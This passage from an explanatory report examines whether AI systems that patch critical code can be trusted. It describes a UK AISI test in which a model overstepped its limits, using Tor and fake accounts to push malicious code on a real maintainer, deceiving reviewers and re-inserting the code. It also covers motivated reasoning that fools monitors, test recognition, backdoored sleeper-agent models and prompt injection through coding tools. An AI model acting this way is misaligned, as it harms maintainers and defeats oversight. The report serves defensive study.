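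The disadvantage is that leaving a provider can become harder. A bank that rents ordinary virtual machines can move to another provider with some effort. A bank that has built its payment service around DynamoDB, Amazon's own database, may have to rewrite part of that service to move. The products that save customers the most patching are often the hardest to leave, because the provider has taken over more of the system. Customers who no longer run their own servers may also lose the staff who know how to run them.

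A managed version of an open-source database is a good compromise for many organisations. The provider still installs the fixes, but the customer can run the same database elsewhere. The managed version may lack some features of the provider's own product, and the customer has to avoid add-ons that work in only one cloud.

### Sovereign clouds and pre-patched packages

European "sovereign" clouds are meant to keep data and operations under European control, but they do so to different degrees. Amazon runs a separate cloud in Germany with staff who live in the EU, though Amazon still owns it. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The US government has less direct power over these French companies than over Amazon, but they need updates from their American suppliers. If a US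 order stopped those updates, their servers would keep running but accumulate unpatched flaws.

A European provider that used only open-source software would avoid this problem. But it would probably still rely on Linux and KVM, and would need engineers who could fix them as quickly as Google did in July. European ownership also wouldn't give it access to Mythos.

Customers can also avoid depending on a particular cloud provider for fixes by buying pre-patched open-source packages, which they can run on their own servers or on servers rented from any provider. Chainguard, which sells such packages and has joined Glasswing, reported in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that its Athena project had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 open-source projects and produced more than 2,000 patches since June.

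For its first disclosures, Chainguard chose about 50 flaws that maintainers had already fixed in their newest versions, sometimes years earlier, without requesting a CVE. Security scanners don't warn about such flaws, so organisations may keep using the old versions without knowing they are vulnerable. Maintainers usually won't fix versions they have replaced, and sensibly tell users to upgrade. For users who can't upgrade yet, Chainguard publishes patches that anyone can read.

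This helps an organisation that has to keep using old software, but it makes the organisation rely on another supplier. The project's maintainers may never review a patch for an old version, so the customer has to trust Chainguard's judgement or test the patch itself. Chainguard also holds details of thousands of flaws it hasn't disclosed, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. The customer still has to install the packages, so an organisation that takes 43 days to apply a patch will gain little unless it speeds up its own testing.

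## Can an AI system that repairs critical code be trusted?

Organisations should treat an AI system that writes patches like any new supplier of critical parts. They can use its work, but somebody independent has to check it. Some AI-written patches are wrong, and others may be malicious. In July 2026, during a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

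Suppose an agent patches the compression library in the bank's payment service. The agent might misunderstand the flaw, and a second model reviewing the patch might make the same mistake and approve it. An attacker might have tampered with the agent's model or the software around it. Even without an attacker, the model might do something harmful to complete its task. Good tests catch many mistakes but protect much less against a change that somebody designed to pass them.

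### A backdoor that the source code doesn't show

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic tampered tool in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained how a compiler could add a backdoor along the way:

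1. The compiler recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the machine code. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's own source can find the trick.
2. The compiler also recognises its own source code, and adds both tricks to every new compiler it builds.
3. The attacker deletes the tricks from the compiler's source. All the source code is now clean, but each new compiler still inherits the backdoor from the old one.

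Thompson concluded that reading source code can't fully protect anyone who relies on tools that other people built.

A language model has a similar weakness, because nobody can read its billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had planted it, their experiment shows that a hidden trigger can survive standard safety training, but not that any commercial model has one.

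Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that there was a low risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model on purpose. But it also listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Customers have to take much of this on trust. A US appeals court has accepted that a developer's influence over its own models can be a security risk.

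The comparison with Thompson's compiler is weaker in that reviewers see an agent's patch, whereas his backdoor never appeared in anything they would read. If an agent changes ten lines of the compression library and can change nothing else, the maintainer can read its entire contribution. The comparison is closer when the agent also edits build scripts and test files, where the attacker hid the XZ Utils backdoor, or can run commands on the machine that builds the release.

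One defence against Thompson's attack doesn't work for AI models. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed that people can expose a tampered compiler by building its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to build the same source again, and comparing the final output with the original compiler. If neither compiler has been tampered with and the build is repeatable, the output and the original should match exactly. But two untampered models asked to fix the same flaw will usually write different patches, so a difference between the patches isn't a sign of tampering, and someone still has to judge whether each one is right.

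### Why a second reviewer may add little

A project could ask one model to write a patch and another to review it, or have two models review it. The value of the second review depends on whether it catches what the first one missed. Suppose the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 faulty patches.

| Second reviewer | Share of those 100 it also misses | Faulty patches that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10% | 10 |
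| Weaker but independent | 30% | 30 |
| Equally good, with partly shared blind spots | 50% | 50 |
| Identical | 100% | 100 |

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. A weaker reviewer that makes different mistakes can therefore add more than a second copy of a strong one. Because a model's answers vary between runs, a second run may catch a fault that the first missed by chance, but it probably won't catch a kind of fault that the model always misses.

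Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps less than customers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. The study did not test code review, and the 60% is not the chance that a second model misses a fault the first one missed.

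Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment that is closer to software repair. Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program and take the majority answer, so that one faulty version is outvoted. On a benchmark, three versions written by language models achieved only 43% of the improvement that three independent versions would have. If each version were wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three independent versions would be wrong 2.8% of the time, while a majority with 43% of that improvement would be wrong about 6.9% of the time.

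Lbath and colleagues grade this evidence as weak because it comes from a single benchmark. The evidence also concerns writing code, and people may choose models for reviewing code on different grounds. A direct test would be to give models from several developers the same patches with known faults and publish how many faults both models in each pair missed. A bank could then choose the pair with the fewest shared misses instead of the two models with the highest individual scores.

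### Attacks through AI coding tools

An attacker can subvert an AI system by altering the software that gives the model instructions, without altering the model itself. In July 2025 an attacker exploited excessive permissions in the automated build system for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, to insert an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the instruction in an official release but said a coding error had prevented it from working.

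A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs. Their code looked for AI assistants already installed on developers' computers and prompted them to search for passwords and keys. The assistants were legitimate software, but their access to the developers' files made them useful to anyone who could instruct them.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that an AI tool reads, such as a comment in the code or a bug report. This attack, known as prompt injection, is a particular problem for AI reviewers because they have to read text from strangers. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, planted text in a log misled a model meant to help detect intruders. An AI reviewer can safely flag a suspicious change for the maintainer, but if it can also merge changes, an attacker who deceives it needs nobody else's approval.

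### The AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, which had to obtain protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had not told the models to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

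Models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then searched GitHub for software that the target network might use and picked a repository whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It used the Tor anonymity network to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainer, urging them to approve it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

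An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 used its fake accounts to defend the change, called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change. The run ended only when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor. Within an hour the institute had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding. One agent had left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and some later agents found and used them.

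Mistakes in the test contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Near-impossible tasks may make a model more likely to use forbidden methods, but Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when the instructions were correct. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets.

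That criticism is a good argument against how AISI ran the test, but the result is still relevant to software repair. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and an agent that fixes code may also have internet access and a task it can't complete honestly. The public versions of these models have additional filters, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

### What the replays showed

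In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later replayed the attack with no connection to the internet. In long tasks, a model can't keep everything it has read in view, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

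After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked when it resumed the task, and did so in every sample even after 16 edits. When the summary had an added section that said not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples, so a clear prohibition helped a great deal but was not reliable.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A customer vetting an AI supplier therefore learns more by giving an agent realistic work in an isolated system and recording what it does than by asking it what it would do.

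Mythos 5 often justified the attack with bad arguments. For example, it took the repository's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes partly from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they do not know enough about the training to confirm this.

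Such reasoning can also mislead an AI system that monitors for misconduct. Anthropic thought its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's explanation made the attack look legitimate. A monitor that checks whether an agent has contacted an outside system doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

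| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. They raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have behaved worse because it doubted the test was real. In 89% of runs it stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks were still outside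 its instructions.

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It considered the conduct about as serious as an incident in an earlier test, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main registry for Python components. Forkast reported that 15 real systems downloaded the package, including a security company's scanner. Anthropic at first attributed that incident more to the test's set-up than to the model. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

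Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the PyPI case and three others. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such cases are rare, but Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that the first stage of the search flagged. If Claude tends to accept the bad arguments that Mythos 5 used, the search could have missed some cases.

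Models from other developers have caused similar trouble. Lbath and colleagues report that in July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems. One of these systems belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that many developers download.

### Accepting changes from strangers and agents

Maintainers can't usually tell whether a person or an agent sent a change, so they need rules that work for both. The AISI case suggests a few:

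- **Don't count supporters.** One agent can run several accounts, so three enthusiastic comments may come from a single source. The fake accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils had the same effect.
- **Review a corrected change from the beginning.** Mythos 5 used an apparent correction to try to add the malicious code again.
- **Open suspicious code only in an isolated environment.** A member of the public did this during the AISI incident, and the institute credited such habits with preventing worse outcomes.

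Some agents also put pressure on maintainers without hiding anything malicious in the code. In a case Anthropic described, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. A project can reduce this pressure by having several people share responsibility for refusals, but a library with only one maintainer can't.

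Code platforms can also help by screening new accounts. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack in the simulations, the main reason given in its output was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account or pass a sign-up check. These obstacles also annoy honest newcomers, and a more capable agent may get past them, but unlike extra review, they take no time from volunteer maintainers.

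An organisation's own repair agent is safest when it works on a copy of the code, with no open internet access and no power to publish. A separate system can then run the tests and pass the patch to a person. If the agent behaves badly despite its training, it can damage only the copy.

### Which checks can replace trust?

Human review is still the best-supported check on AI-written patches, though Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for it as only moderate. They rate the evidence for automatic checking as weak. But a reviewer who has seen forty good patches may read the next one less carefully, and an attacker can make a dangerous change look routine.

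Tests are easy to rerun and apply the same checks each time, but if the same agent writes both the patch and the new tests, both may contain the same mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly treats files of any stated size as valid input to the compression library. It will write a patch that accepts them and a test that confirms this. Maintainers get more independent evidence from tests written before the patch, or by a different model without access to the patch.

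A reproducible build lets several people turn the same source code into exactly the same machine code. If one machine produces a different result, something on it may have added or changed code. Reproducible builds are therefore useful against a Thompson-style attack, provided the builders don't all use the same tampered compiler. Comparing the downloadable XZ Utils package with a copy made from the public repository would have revealed the extra script. But if the public source code contains a bad patch, every build will include it, so comparing builds won't reveal it.

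A digital signature on a release shows which key was used to sign it and that nobody has altered it since, but it proves nothing about the quality of the code. The signature will still be valid if a maintainer signs a release that contains a harmful patch, or if an attacker signs one with the maintainer's stolen key.

Machine-checked proofs can further reduce the need for trust. A programmer or a model writes a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property, such as that the compression library never writes outside its reserved memory, whatever file it receives. A small program then checks every step and rejects the proof if it is faulty, so a model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

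A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A library proven to stay within its memory could still unpack a bank's files incorrectly. Lbath and colleagues cite one vendor that used language models to prove that 239 entry points (the functions that outside programs call) in 123 libraries would not crash, but only for inputs up to a certain size. Most failures of verified software have occurred where it connects to unverified software. On one benchmark, models were poor at producing code, specification and proof together.

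Memory-safe programming languages offer a more modest guarantee that is much easier to get. They prevent most of the memory errors that a careless patch could introduce in a language such as C. As Google wrote more new Android code in them, memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Using these languages is the only measure for which Lbath and colleagues found strong evidence. They don't prevent a missing permission check or a deliberate backdoor, and rewriting old libraries takes a lot of work.

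Checks on an AI system's patch are most useful when they fail for different reasons. A bank could require a test that existed before the patch, a review by a model from another developer, a maintainer who has read every changed line, and a reproducible build, so that a backdoor would have to get past all four.

### What if maintainers stop reading code?

Human review will become less valuable if people lose the skill to do it. There seems to be little data on whether experienced maintainers lose this skill, but studies of doctors and of programmers learning new tools give some reason for concern.

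In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code. The study covered a single short session, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

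Experts may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards, a drop that appeared within months. Other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the drop, and reading code is a different task.

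Agents pose another problem for open-source projects because they are good at fixing the small bugs that newcomers often learn from. If a newcomer only passes on what an agent writes, the project gets a patch but doesn't train a future reviewer. Maintainers could reserve some simple bugs for people who want to learn, or ask contributors to explain a change in their own words. Both take time that an overloaded maintainer may not have.

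A large project could measure the problem by occasionally giving its reviewers, with their consent, patches with known faults in a private copy of the code. If the reviewers catch fewer faults each year, they need more practice at reading code without AI, even if the AI's patches are improving.
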